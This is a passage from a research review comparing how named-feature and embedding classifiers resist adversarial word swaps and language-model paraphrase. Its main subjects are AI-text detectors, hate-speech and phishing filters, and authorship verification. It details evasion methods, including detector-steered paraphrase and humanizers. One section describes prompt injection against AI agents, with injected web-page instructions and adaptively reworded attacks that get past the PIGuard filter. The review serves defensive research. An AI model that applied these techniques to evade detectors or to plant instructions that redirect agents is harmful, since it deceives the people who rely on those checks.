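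In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-written text. Seven measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since AI text tends to use words to which a model assigns high probability. A person can understand and check "average predictability of the words", so it counts as a named feature. The other two detectors are neural networks trained for the task. The synonym program replaced about a fifth of the words in each text. The table shows four of the detectors, with thresholds set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

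| Detector | What it uses | AUC before | AUC after | AI texts caught before | AI texts caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Average predictability | 0.752 | 0.514 | 21% | 9% |
| Binoculars | Predictability to a pair of models | 0.854 | 0.673 | 74% | 30% |
| RADAR | Embedding | 0.874 | 0.866 | 24% | 16% |
| RoBERTa | Embedding | 0.724 | 0.696 | 23% | 17% |

The attack barely lowered the embedding classifiers' AUC, while log-likelihood's fell almost to the level of guessing. But Binoculars still detected more AI text after the attack than either embedding classifier had before it. An operator who has to keep false accusations to 1% might well prefer Binoculars, even though its performance dropped the most.

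Log-likelihood, like the Flesch index, is an average over the whole text, so averaging can't be the only thing that protected the statistics of Crothers and colleagues. The direction of the changes probably matters too. A synonym may have more or fewer syllables than the original word, so the changes partly cancel out over many swaps. But a synonym is nearly always less predictable than the word the language model chose, so nearly every swap lowers the average log-likelihood.

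An embedding classifier can depend on a similar surface property that nobody has named. For instance, the RoBERTa detector in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) treated formality as a sign of machine writing and wrongly flagged 76% of academic texts.

Two other experiments without a search against the target also favoured embeddings, this time over features that record individual words. *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (2022) describes a program that replaced one to three words per message on average, using a separate classifier trained on other data to select them. The researchers gave the altered messages to BERT and to a linear classifier that records which words and short phrases occur in a message. BERT's detection rate fell by around 20% less than the linear classifier's, though one version of the program still lowered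 the share of bullying messages BERT caught from 54% to 42%. The comparison is somewhat biased in BERT's favour because the substitute words came from the same language model. The gap between the two classifiers was smaller when a fine-tuned network selected the words to replace.

*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026) covers scam text messages in English and Swahili. One of the attacks it tested replaced key words with translations into the other language, which is close to using synonyms. This attack cut the F1 score, which combines the share of scams caught with the share of flagged messages that are scams, by 70% for a random forest that used word frequencies and by 25% for boosted trees using the same features. Two multilingual networks lost only 3% and 5%, probably because their training had given similar embeddings to words with the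 same meaning in different languages.

Disguised and misspelled characters did even more harm to the tree-based classifiers, which lost 95% and 99% of their scores. Untargeted attacks lowered the networks' scores by less than 3%, so Chiuseni and colleagues targeted the words to which the networks gave most attention. The disguised characters then lowered the networks' scores by 15% and 23%. These percentages are rough because the test included only about 71 scam messages.

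These results are consistent with each other if most synonym swaps shift an embedding slightly, in no particular direction, while a few shift it far towards the other category. A program that makes swaps without testing their effect would rarely find those few, whereas TextFooler tries many swaps and keeps the best. Classifiers that use word lists or word counts are vulnerable even to untested swaps, because replacing a suspicious word removes the feature altogether.

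Blind swaps also remain hard to defend against. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a competition to build detectors of AI text, in which teams had the code that produced the attacks. Synonym swaps were still among the three most difficult attacks, with a detection rate of 61.3%, although the two winning teams caught 97.7% of AI texts overall.

### Words, letters and lists of insults

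*All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) had earlier reached a related conclusion about hate speech detection, using seven detectors rebuilt from previous work. Five worked with whole words. One was a linear classifier that used words and short phrases, and the other four were neural networks that turned each word into an embedding. The remaining two used sequences of one to five characters, such as "idio", which are also named features because anyone can check whether a text contains them.

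The attacks inserted typos, replaced letters with digits, changed the spacing or added harmless words. The most effective one removed all the spaces and added the word "love". The table shows its effect on the F1 score.

| Detector | Features | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Words and phrases | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Four neural networks | Word embeddings | 0.36–0.79 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Linear | Character sequences | 0.75 | 0.52 |
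| Small neural network | Character sequences | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The word-based detectors failed completely, whether or not their features had names, because without spaces the whole message becomes one unknown word. Most character sequences remain intact, so the other two detectors still had familiar sequences to use. The unit of text a detector measures therefore mattered more here than whether people could read its features.

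This evidence comes from older systems and is not a guide to current ones, and none of these edits is a paraphrase. The attack also depended on careless text preparation. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, repeated it on detectors that split run-together text back into words and found that it had little or no effect on most of them.

Rusert and colleagues then tried word substitution. Their program couldn't query the target classifier, so it used a different one to find the most influential words in an offensive tweet, and replaced them until that classifier no longer flagged the tweet. The replacements came from word embeddings adjusted to fit 8.5 million deleted tweets that automatic classifiers had missed. The researchers tested four neural systems and a detector that flags any tweet containing a word from a list of offensive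 words. The table gives the percentage of offensive tweets that each detector caught in two collections, averaged over the classifiers used to guide the substitutions.

| Detector | First collection: before | After | Second collection: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 54 | 38 | 82 | 41 |
| BERT system A | 61 | 35 | 96 | 52 |
| BERT system B | 69 | 32 | 93 | 39 |
| Three older networks combined | 66 | 37 | 99 | 56 |
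| Google's Perspective | 68 | 41 | 97 | 54 |

In the first collection, the word list lost the smallest share of its detections (30%), but in the second it lost the second-largest share (50%). The two BERT systems differed from each other by about as much as the word list differed from the networks. Rusert and colleagues attribute the difference between the BERT systems to how the text was prepared, since system B discards common function words and so loses context.

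The test probably understated how easy the word list is to evade. The program wasn't trained against the list, because a list returns only yes or no and gives no score to improve on. The list did have some influence, as one of the classifiers used to select the deleted tweets. Anyone who had the list could look up which words to avoid and wouldn't need a practice classifier. But replacing those words with milder ones also makes the insult milder. Readers judged that 62% of a sample of 50 altered tweets kept their meaning and another 34% kept part of it.

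More recent work on hate speech has focused on neural detectors. In *HateBench* (2025), TextFooler was the most effective attack on them, and most attacks needed more than 100 queries per message. In a small sample of messages altered by attacks other than paraphrase, between 71% and 100% were still as hateful as the originals, depending on the attack. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeats these attacks with hate speech from other language models. It includes a version of TextFooler that does not replace words for identity groups, because a message that no longer names its target has lost part of its content. Neither study compares embeddings with a named feature basis.

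### The same altered emails for both classifiers

*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026) compares a classifier with named features and an embedding classifier on the same texts. The first was a linear classifier using the frequencies of 20,000 words and two-word phrases, and the second was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The linear classifier was trained on a collection of emails, and DistilBERT on part of the same collection. Both were about 99% accurate on ordinary emails. Ahmed and Pourmoafi then tested them on 275 emails that other researchers had altered with TextFooler, DeepWordBug and two similar programs.

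| Measure | Word frequencies | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on altered emails | 64.00% | 63.64% |
| Phishing emails missed | 21 of 163 | 15 of 163 |
| Legitimate emails wrongly flagged | 78 of 112 | 85 of 112 |

The accuracies differ by one email, but this is weak evidence that the two classifiers are equally hard to evade. Both flagged most of the legitimate emails, and a classifier that flags nearly everything will miss little phishing. At a threshold with few enough false alarms for practical use, both would have missed more phishing, and one might have missed much more than the other.

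The test used altered emails published in 2023, and nobody searched for new word swaps that would fool these two classifiers. If untargeted swaps harm embedding-based classifiers less than targeted ones do, the test favours DistilBERT. There is also no test on unaltered versions of the same 275 emails. The emails came from a different source from the training data, which may explain part of the fall in accuracy, as with the change of subject in the first experiment on disguised writing.

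The two classifiers often failed on different emails. At least one was right about 200 of the 275, while the better one alone was right about 176. This may partly explain why combining the two kinds of feature worked for Crothers and colleagues.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair test would train both classifiers on the same texts and use the same algorithm to turn features into a decision, as Crothers and colleagues did. Before the attack, the classifiers should also catch about the same share of texts at the same false positive rate. If one is more accurate, researchers could compare them only on texts that both classify correctly with similar confidence.

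The thresholds have to stay fixed during the attack, and texts the classifier should pass need the same alterations as texts it should flag. When Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into AI texts only, the AUC of the log-likelihood detector rose from 0.752 to 0.996, because the characters made any text look machine-written. When they inserted the characters into human texts too, the AUC was 0.576 and the detector wrongly flagged 98% of the human texts. Innocent writers use grammar checkers and copy text between programs, which can alter it in similar ways.

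The program should search afresh against each classifier, with the same limits on queries and on changes to the text. It should also have edits that suit both kinds of classifier, which for named statistics means splitting and joining sentences as well as swapping words. Word swaps alone may be too weak a test even of some neural detectors, since greedy swaps found almost no evasions of a 2026 detector described in the section on whole-text paraphrase. One solution is to run several attacks on every text and count the classifier as evaded if any succeeds. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a set of tests for models that make decisions from text and images, does this, although it doesn't equalise the number of queries across attacks.

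*DecisionRobust* also includes two baselines. One submits the unchanged text eight times to check whether the model's answer varies by itself, and the other tries four paraphrases made without feedback from the model. An experiment needs the second baseline to separate the effect of searching for weaknesses from the effect of rewording alone.

A substitution should count as a success only if the text keeps its meaning. For one group of texts in *DecisionRobust*, TextFooler had a higher success rate than DeepWordBug, but a much lower one after the researchers excluded texts whose correct label had changed. The same check could reverse a comparison between classifiers if one of them fails only when the program has changed the text's meaning.

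Finally, the test needs enough texts. The gap that Crothers and colleagues found is obvious with 200 texts, but a fairer comparison would probably produce a smaller gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 15% and 25%, researchers would need about 250 correctly classified texts for each classifier.

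## Whole-text paraphrase by language models

A language model can join sentences, reorder points and change the tone of a text as well as swap its words. The named statistics in the previous section withstood TextFooler partly because TextFooler couldn't change sentence length, which a language model can.

Most experiments with whole-text paraphrase test detectors of AI-written text. Anyone who writes with a language model can also ask one to reword the result, and companies sell "humanizers" that do this. These detectors are also convenient to study because researchers can generate thousands of texts cheaply. They don't need judges to decide whether rewording has changed the correct label, since text that one model writes and another rewords is still AI-written.

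These detectors are a harder case for the defender than scam filters, because most of the evidence of AI authorship is in the wording.

A plain paraphrase often leaves AI text nearly as easy to detect as before, but using a detector's score to guide the paraphrase gets most texts past the detector.

### Rewriting without feedback

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to make AI-written texts sound more human. A fine-tuned RoBERTa detector still flagged 95% of the texts after three rounds of rewriting.

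The rewriting made the texts less like human writing in verb variety. The ratio of different verbs to total verbs rose from 0.77 to 0.92, while human texts averaged 0.57. Some of this rise is probably due to length, because the rewritten texts averaged only 18 verbs and short texts have less room for repetition. In a related test, one of the few AI texts to escape detection was an explanation for small children that kept repeating sentences such as "The grass gets eaten by the bunny."

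The detector with the 95% figure is the one from the previous section that wrongly flagged most academic texts. When Creanga and Dinu raised its threshold enough to remove these false positives, the detector caught only 1.2% of the AI texts, so the 95% figure doesn't mean it would be useful in practice.

Creanga and Dinu also attacked the detector by swapping words. A second network proposed replacements, and the program looked for the one that lowered the detector's score the most. For 49 of 50 texts, it found no replacement worth making. They infer that the detector relies on evidence spread across the whole text. Another possible explanation is that a detector that is almost certain may give nearly the same score after any single swap, which would leave the search with little guidance even if several swaps together would change the detector's decision.

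Creanga and Dinu tested a detector based on the events in a text, which a faithful paraphrase should preserve. The detector identified events by extracting verbs, so its features depended on wording rather than on the events themselves, and paraphrase changed 87% of the event sequences. In one example, "analyze" and "discover" became "examine" and "reveal". The detector's AUC was between 0.39 and 0.58 before any attack, so the test shows how easily its features change but not how often paraphrase would evade a detector that worked.

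### Light and heavy rewriting

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared two levels of rewriting. A small language model reworded 200 AI-written answers from each of two collections. Light rewriting varied the sentence length and made the tone less formal. Heavy rewriting started from the lightly rewritten text, removed typical AI patterns and allowed small grammatical errors.

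Light rewriting made the texts easier to detect in nine of ten tests of five fine-tuned networks on both collections. The exception was DistilBERT on ChatGPT's answers, where the AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.951. Heavy rewriting lowered the AUC of four of the five networks below its original level on both collections. The networks then flagged 67.5% to 91% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with at least 99.5% before any rewriting.

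The benchmark also includes a classifier with more than 60 named features, such as readability scores, parts of speech and the frequency of stock AI phrases. On ordinary ChatGPT answers, its AUC was 0.9996 and RoBERTa's was 0.9994. Testing both on the same rewrites would have been close to the fair comparison described in the previous section. Baidya and colleagues write that they tested all their detectors on the rewrites, but they report results only for the five fine-tuned networks, all embedding classifiers.

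Another test in the benchmark weakly suggests that the named features might have done worse. Baidya and colleagues trained classifiers on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on another model's answers to different questions. The AUC fell to 0.863 for the named features and 0.974 for RoBERTa. Rewording by another model is a similar change because it mixes a second model's style into the text. But the AUC for DeBERTa, another fine-tuned network, fell to 0.876, so an embedding doesn't guarantee good performance on unfamiliar text.

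### When paraphrase looks more like AI

Shill and Nandi, whose synonym experiment appears in the previous section, also tested their nine detectors on texts reworded by DIPPER, a language model built for paraphrasing. The table shows six of the detectors, with thresholds set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. The last column gives the share of human texts that each detector flagged after DIPPER reworded them.

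| Detector | What it uses | AUC before | AUC after | AI texts caught before | AI texts caught after | Reworded human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Average predictability | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Lastde | Pattern of predictability through the text | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability compared with likely alternatives | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% | 20% |
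| Binoculars | Predictability to a pair of models | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% | 14% |
| RADAR | Embedding | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa | Embedding | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% | 7% |

The AUC rose for five of the nine detectors, yet all nine caught fewer AI texts. Both can happen if paraphrase makes the AI texts' scores more alike. For example, suppose three human texts score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, three AI texts score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.8. The AI text scores higher in six of the nine human-AI pairs, so the AUC is 0.67, and the detector catches two AI texts. If paraphrase moves all three AI texts to 0.7, the AUC rises to 1.0 but the detector catches none of them.

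The higher AUCs also depend on comparing reworded AI texts with untouched human ones. When Shill and Nandi compared reworded AI texts with reworded human texts, Binoculars' AUC was 0.81, lower than before the attack. DIPPER seems to leave its own traces on whatever it rewords.

Neither kind of classifier was clearly harder to evade in these results. RADAR and RoBERTa, which use embeddings, lost 13% and 17% of their detections. Among the detectors that measure predictability, a named feature, the loss ranged from 8% for Binoculars to 71% for log-likelihood. The loss therefore depended more on how a detector measured predictability than on whether it used a named feature.

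### Whose text the model rewords

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, separated the effect of rewording AI text from that of rewording human text. They started with 1,800 human texts and used four language models to write matching texts, reword the human ones and reword their own output. The table shows how many texts three detectors flagged when the threshold allowed 1% false positives on the original human texts.

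| Detector | AI text | AI text reworded by the same model | Human text reworded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 78% | 31% |
| Binoculars | 94% | 83% | 15% |
| RADAR | 67% | 65% | 12% |

A second pass by the same model removed little of the evidence. But the models reworded the human texts more than their own, which may partly explain the gap between the last two columns.

Binoculars flagged 15% of the reworded human texts here and 14% in Shill and Nandi's experiment. Perrone and Romano count these as detections, while Shill and Nandi count them as false accusations. Which is right depends on the rule the detector is used to enforce. A student who writes an essay and has a model polish it may have broken a ban on AI tools, but not a ban on having AI write the essay.

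Some of these detectors also perform poorly on text from newer models. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had language models rewrite passages from US government agencies in a typical AI style. On rewrites by two models released in 2026, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUCs below 0.4, so they usually rated the human original as more machine-like than the rewrite. An open humanizer then reworded all the AI versions, including those by older models. This raised the AUC of Binoculars from 0.54 to 0.65, so once again plain paraphrase made AI text easier to detect.

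The best detector in that experiment was Jev, a general-purpose model. The researchers simply asked it who had produced each text. The humanizer lowered its AUC from 0.94 to 0.86. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human texts, the share of AI versions it caught fell from 73% to 57%. Jev doesn't use a list of named features, but it is much newer than the detectors it beat, so its lead is weak evidence about whether named features help.

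### The same paraphrases against named features and embeddings

A more direct comparison comes from *authorship verification*, in which a classifier decides whether a particular person wrote a text. Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, trained classifiers for 25 people who had written film reviews, business reviews or blog posts. They then asked Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 to reword each person's texts to hide the author but keep the meaning.

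Two of the classifiers used Writeprints, a set of named features that includes word lengths, function words, punctuation and misspellings. The third was a fine-tuned BERT network. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Classifier | Original texts | Reworded by Llama 3.1 | Reworded by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named features, logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Named features, boosted trees | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
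| BERT | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Neither paraphraser had access to a classifier's features or scores, so knowing the feature names can't explain why the named-feature classifiers lost more. The difference is modest. Llama's paraphrases lowered the score by 54% for logistic regression and 47% for BERT, and GPT-4's lowered it by 40% and 33%. Boosted trees did worse than logistic regression on the same features, by up to 0.09, so the learning algorithm also matters. BERT may have had an advantage because it can learn a person's usual topics, which a paraphrase keeps, whereas Writeprints mainly measures style.

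The effect varied widely between authors, which the averages don't show. Llama's paraphrases lowered BERT's score for one film reviewer from 0.99 to 0.00, but for another only from 0.98 to 0.84. Logistic regression's scores fell similarly, from 0.96 to 0.01 for the first reviewer and from 0.95 to 0.72 for the second. This may be because language models impose their own style on what they reword, and some people already write in a similar way. An anonymous writer can't assume that a paraphrase will hide them just because it hides most people.

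Shokri and colleagues didn't measure whether the paraphrases kept the meaning. Llama hid authors better than GPT-4, but it may have done so by changing the meaning more. The researchers also tried telling the models which feature to change for each author, which the next section covers.

### Paraphrase steered by a detector

Results change sharply when a detector guides the rewriting. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword AI texts one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, the model generated several options for the next piece, a detector scored the text with each option added, and the program kept the one rated most human.

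They tested the results on eight detectors. Two of these look for watermarks, statistical patterns that a model's operator builds into its choice of words. The table gives the share of AI texts that each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate. In the last column, RoBERTa-Large was the only one of the eight that guided the paraphrase.

| Detector | What it uses | Unaltered | Plain paraphrase | Steered by RoBERTa-Large |
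|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | Embedding | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa-Base | Embedding | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE | Embedding | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | Embedding | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR | Predictability | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| KGW | Watermark | 100.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Unigram | Watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |

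On average, plain paraphrase lowered the detection rate by 30%, and steered paraphrase lowered it by 88%. Using one of the other three embedding classifiers as the guide lowered it by 81% to 87%. Repeating the plain paraphrase was much less effective than steering it. After three rounds, MAGE still caught 58.5% of the texts and Fast-DetectGPT caught 27.6%.

Several of these detectors caught few texts even before the attack, so their small losses in percentage points show less of its effect than their AUCs do. RoBERTa-Large's AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.15, which means it usually rated the steered paraphrases as more human than text written by people.

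Cheng and colleagues suggest that evasion transfers between detectors because all good detectors have to avoid flagging human writing, and so learn roughly the same patterns in it. If a paraphrase brings a text closer to the patterns one detector has learned, the other detectors should also rate it as more human.

Their measurements of *perplexity*, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict, support part of this explanation. Human texts averaged 15.0, plain paraphrases 9.3 and paraphrases steered by RoBERTa-Large 14.3. Plain paraphrase made the texts unusually predictable, which may be why Fast-DetectGPT's AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.87. Steering brought predictability back to about the human level, and the AUC fell to 0.34.

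Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR measure how predictable a text is, so their losses may have a simpler explanation. Choosing words for any reason other than their probability tends to make a text less predictable, so even a poor guide might have helped the paraphrases evade these two detectors. Researchers could test this by guiding the paraphrase with an irrelevant score. Lower predictability wouldn't so easily explain the losses of MAGE and RADAR, which classify texts from embeddings.

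### What transfer means for an anonymous embedding

In this experiment, the attacker guided the paraphrase with RoBERTa-Large's score and didn't need to know what the numbers in its embedding meant. Embeddings are supposed to protect classifiers because attackers can't interpret those numbers. The paraphrased text evaded other classifiers whose features and scores the attacker had never seen.

Limits on queries don't help much against such an attack, because the attacker can practice entirely on a detector that anyone can download, then submit the finished text once. Keeping feature names secret would also have done little to protect Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, which lost about 99% of their detections to an attack that didn't use them.

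The word swaps in the second section transferred much less well, as BERT correctly classified most reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool other networks. This may be partly because TextFooler stops as soon as one classifier's decision changes, whereas the steered paraphraser kept selecting human-looking words to the end of the text. The tasks also differ, since a word can change how one network classifies a film review because of a quirk that other networks don't share.

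The choice of guide still made some difference. MAGE detected 14.2% of the texts when RoBERTa-Large guided the paraphrase, but only 4.5% when MAGE itself did. Keeping a classifier private can therefore preserve some protection, because attackers can't use its scores. A private classifier with named features could have the same protection, as long as the operator doesn't disclose the names.

How far this applies to other kinds of classifier depends on whether attackers can find a good substitute to practise on. Free detectors of AI text are plentiful, but someone trying to get past a company's own fraud filter may find nothing similar. The experiment didn't include commercial detectors.

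### How much of the message survives

Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the paraphrases from 1 to 5. Plain paraphrases averaged 4.75, those steered by RoBERTa-Large averaged 4.48, and those produced by three rounds of plain paraphrasing averaged 4.26. Steering therefore lowered GPT-4o's ratings less than repeated paraphrasing did.

That judgement looks generous. One example, a medical text, linked near misses in patient care to several factors and recommended covering the topic better in medical courses. The steered paraphrase said it was "essential to overhaul the medical curriculum". GPT-4o gave the paraphrase 5 out of 5, although the paraphrase had turned a modest suggestion into a demand.

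Checks on specific details find many more errors. Wang and colleagues used a program to test whether numbers, names and quoted passages survived rewording by 11 commercial humanizers. Depending on the tool, 35% to 65% of the texts containing such details had at least one changed or dropped. Most of the changes were to quoted passages, many of which were sample phrases rather than something a person had said. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%.

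Among the 11 tools, those that evaded detectors better tended to be less accurate, but with so few tools this correlation could be due to chance. The two worst at evasion altered details in 45% and 55% of texts. Someone who rewords a single message can check it and correct the errors, so these figures mostly measure the risk of using a humanizer without checking its output.

### Training on paraphrases

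A defender can respond by training a classifier on paraphrased texts. RADAR was trained against a paraphrasing model, and this seems to work well against plain paraphrase. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, plain paraphrase raised RADAR's AUC from 0.77 to 0.88. Steered paraphrase brought the AUC back to 0.77 and cut the share of texts RADAR caught by 64%, the smallest drop among the eight detectors. But RADAR had caught only 12.4% of the texts to begin with.

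Another defense is to paraphrase every text before scoring it, which is meant to remove the attacker's choice of words. When Shill and Nandi tried this with five paraphrases of each text, Fast-DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered texts and from 0.96 to 0.77 on AI texts that an attacker had already paraphrased. The extra paraphrases removed evidence of who had written the text along with any changes made to hide it.

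In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) tested training on paraphrases in a different setting. AI agents that read web pages or emails for a user can mistake text in them for instructions. For example, an attacker might add a sentence to a web page telling the agent to send the attacker money. The researchers built an embedding classifier that deletes such sentences before the agent reads them. It uses each sentence's embedding and how the sentence changes the embedding of the user's request and the whole document.

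Their attacker was a language model that repeatedly reworded each malicious instruction and learned after each attempt whether the agent had obeyed. This is also steered paraphrase, but guided by the agent's behaviour rather than a score. It exposed weaknesses that fixed attacks had missed. Against the existing detector PIGuard, none of the fixed attacks on one set of tasks succeeded, but 26.7% of the adapted ones did.

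To train their own classifier, Liu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the malicious instructions in several styles, without using the classifier's output. They varied the weight of these paraphrases in training. The table shows the results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini on two sets of tasks, AgentDojo and the more complex AgentDyn. "Tasks done" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when it was not under attack.

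| Weight of paraphrases in training | AgentDojo: tasks done | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks done | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.5% | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

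The classifier provided most of the protection before any training on paraphrases. Such training then stopped every attack on AgentDojo, although the attacker's steered rewordings were stronger than the plain ones used in training. But the classifier also deleted legitimate sentences, so the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. On AgentDyn, a weight of 5% left the agent almost useless. The best setting also varied by type of task. For banking tasks, the training made attacks much less successful and barely reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed, while for GitHub tasks it reduced that number a lot and gave little extra protection.

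An attack that gets past the classifier can still fail if the agent ignores the instruction, so these success rates aren't the same as evasion rates.

Liu and colleagues also trained the classifier without writing any paraphrases. They shifted the embeddings of malicious sentences slightly in the direction that would most mislead the classifier, and trained it to flag the shifted embeddings. This worked almost as well. With a weight of 1%, 4.2% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded and the agent completed 49.4% of ordinary tasks.

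An attacker who calculates such a shift still has to find words that produce it, which is the inverse feature-mapping problem from the second section. But the defender can train directly on the shifted embedding, even if no real sentence produces it. This defense doesn't require anonymous features. Tong and colleagues had similar success when they retrained a PDF detector, which used named features, on simulated attacks.

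## Paraphrase guided by a list of named features

The steered paraphrases in the previous section needed only a detector's score. Dugan and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether feature names help with evasion. They gave a language model the named features that had made a detector flag a text and asked it to rewrite the text. In seven of nine tests, one rewrite with this list evaded detection more often than any rewrite without it. But the list came with other information, so the experiment doesn't show how much the names themselves contributed.

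### Turning a neural detector into a named-feature one

Dugan and colleagues started with Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google, and fine-tuned it to detect AI-written text. The network represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, x, which it updates layer by layer. A sparse autoencoder converts x into a much longer list of features, h, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

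h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

The autoencoder learns the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. The function σ typically replaces negative values with zero, which switches those features off. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between x and the copy. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the features, multiplied by a constant, λ. It penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each token with only a few of them. Dugan and colleagues used four layers of the network, with 16,384 features for each. In their detector for general text, the copies left 3% to 5% of the variation in x unexplained.

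A feature's value for a document is its highest value on any token. If a feature responds to the word "thorough", one strong occurrence counts as much as ten.

A language model then describes each feature and tests the description, as described in the first section. Each description's score is the rank correlation between the feature strengths the model predicts from it and the true strengths. The score is 1 if the predictions put the texts in the right order and around 0 if they are random. Dugan and colleagues kept features whose descriptions scored above 0.7, or above 0.85 for the main rewriting experiment.

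The last step trains a linear classifier on these features. It chooses weights β that minimise

prediction error + λ‖β‖₁

This λ is a separate constant. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, so people can read through the features behind a decision. With the stricter threshold, about 26 features contributed to the score of a typical general text.

One of their examples is a peer review written by GPT-4o. The features that suggested AI authorship added 2.22 to its score, those that suggested a human subtracted 0.18, and the constant subtracted about 0.5. The total was 1.55, which the logistic function turns into a confidence of 82%. The largest contribution, 0.27, came from the word "innovative" and its variants. Removing the seven largest contributions would lower the score by only 1.35, leaving the confidence above 50%.

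That example comes from one of two variants that take their features from Gemma without fine-tuning it. One uses a ready-made autoencoder, and the other uses an autoencoder trained further on texts from the detection task. Only the version built on the fine-tuned network, called the converted detector below, is a neural detector turned into a named-feature one.

### What the conversion costs in accuracy

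The table compares these detectors with the original neural network and with a linear classifier that uses gram2vec's more than 930 surface measures. It gives the share of AI texts each one catches at a 5% false positive rate. The training data came from COLING, a collection of human texts and output from many language models. RAID is a separate collection.

| Detector | Texts like the training data | COLING test texts | RAID |
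|---|---|---|---|
| gram2vec | 36.2% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| Original neural detector | 98.9% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
| Converted detector | 96.7% | 49.1% | 64.5% |
| Ordinary Gemma, ready-made autoencoder | 75.5% | 61.3% | 78.6% |
| Ordinary Gemma, retrained autoencoder | 81.4% | 89.2% | 84.4% |

Conversion reduced accuracy slightly on familiar texts and more on RAID. The two variants that use ordinary Gemma did better than the original neural detector on unfamiliar texts, possibly because fine-tuning had made the original rely on quirks of the training data.

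Some of gram2vec's weakness comes from the linear classifier. With boosted trees instead, gram2vec caught 69.2% of the familiar texts, though the same change made the converted detector slightly worse. The task also matters a lot. When Dugan and colleagues built separate detectors for peer reviews, even gram2vec with a linear classifier caught almost every AI review at a 1% false positive rate.

### Editing one named feature at a time

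The argument that names help the attacker assumes that someone who knows a feature's name knows what to edit. Dugan and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,000 documents from each collection, half of them written by people. They gave a small Gemini model the description of one feature at a time and asked it to remove that feature while changing as little else as possible.

The results varied with the description. In the table, a change of 1 equals the feature's typical value.

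| What the description refers to | Change in that feature | Average change in other features |
|---|---|---|
| The word "paper" in a review | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Words that contribute to a descriptive narrative style | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Punctuation such as full stops and apostrophes | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The model could remove a specific word cleanly, but when it tried to make a text less descriptive, it changed other features more than the intended one. It could hardly remove full stops from ordinary prose. These are the side-effect features described in the second section, and they can help an attacker by accident. For example, switching off the narrative-style feature inside the detector lowered the AI score by 0.21 on average, while rewriting the text to remove that feature lowered the score by 0.54.

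The researchers also checked how well a feature's influence inside the detector predicted the effect of editing it out of the text. The rank correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81 for peer reviews and between 0.36 and 0.62 for general text. With the ready-made autoencoder on general text, the predicted and actual effects had the same direction for only 60% of well-described features. For the other 40%, an attacker who followed the list would on average have moved the score the wrong way.

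Better descriptions made editing more predictable. In the converted detector for peer reviews, the correlation was 0.78 for the quarter of features whose descriptions scored lowest and 0.87 for the quarter that scored highest.

### Rewriting 2,500 documents

In the main experiment, Gemini rewrote 2,500 AI-written documents from each collection in five ways, with instructions to change few words and keep the meaning.

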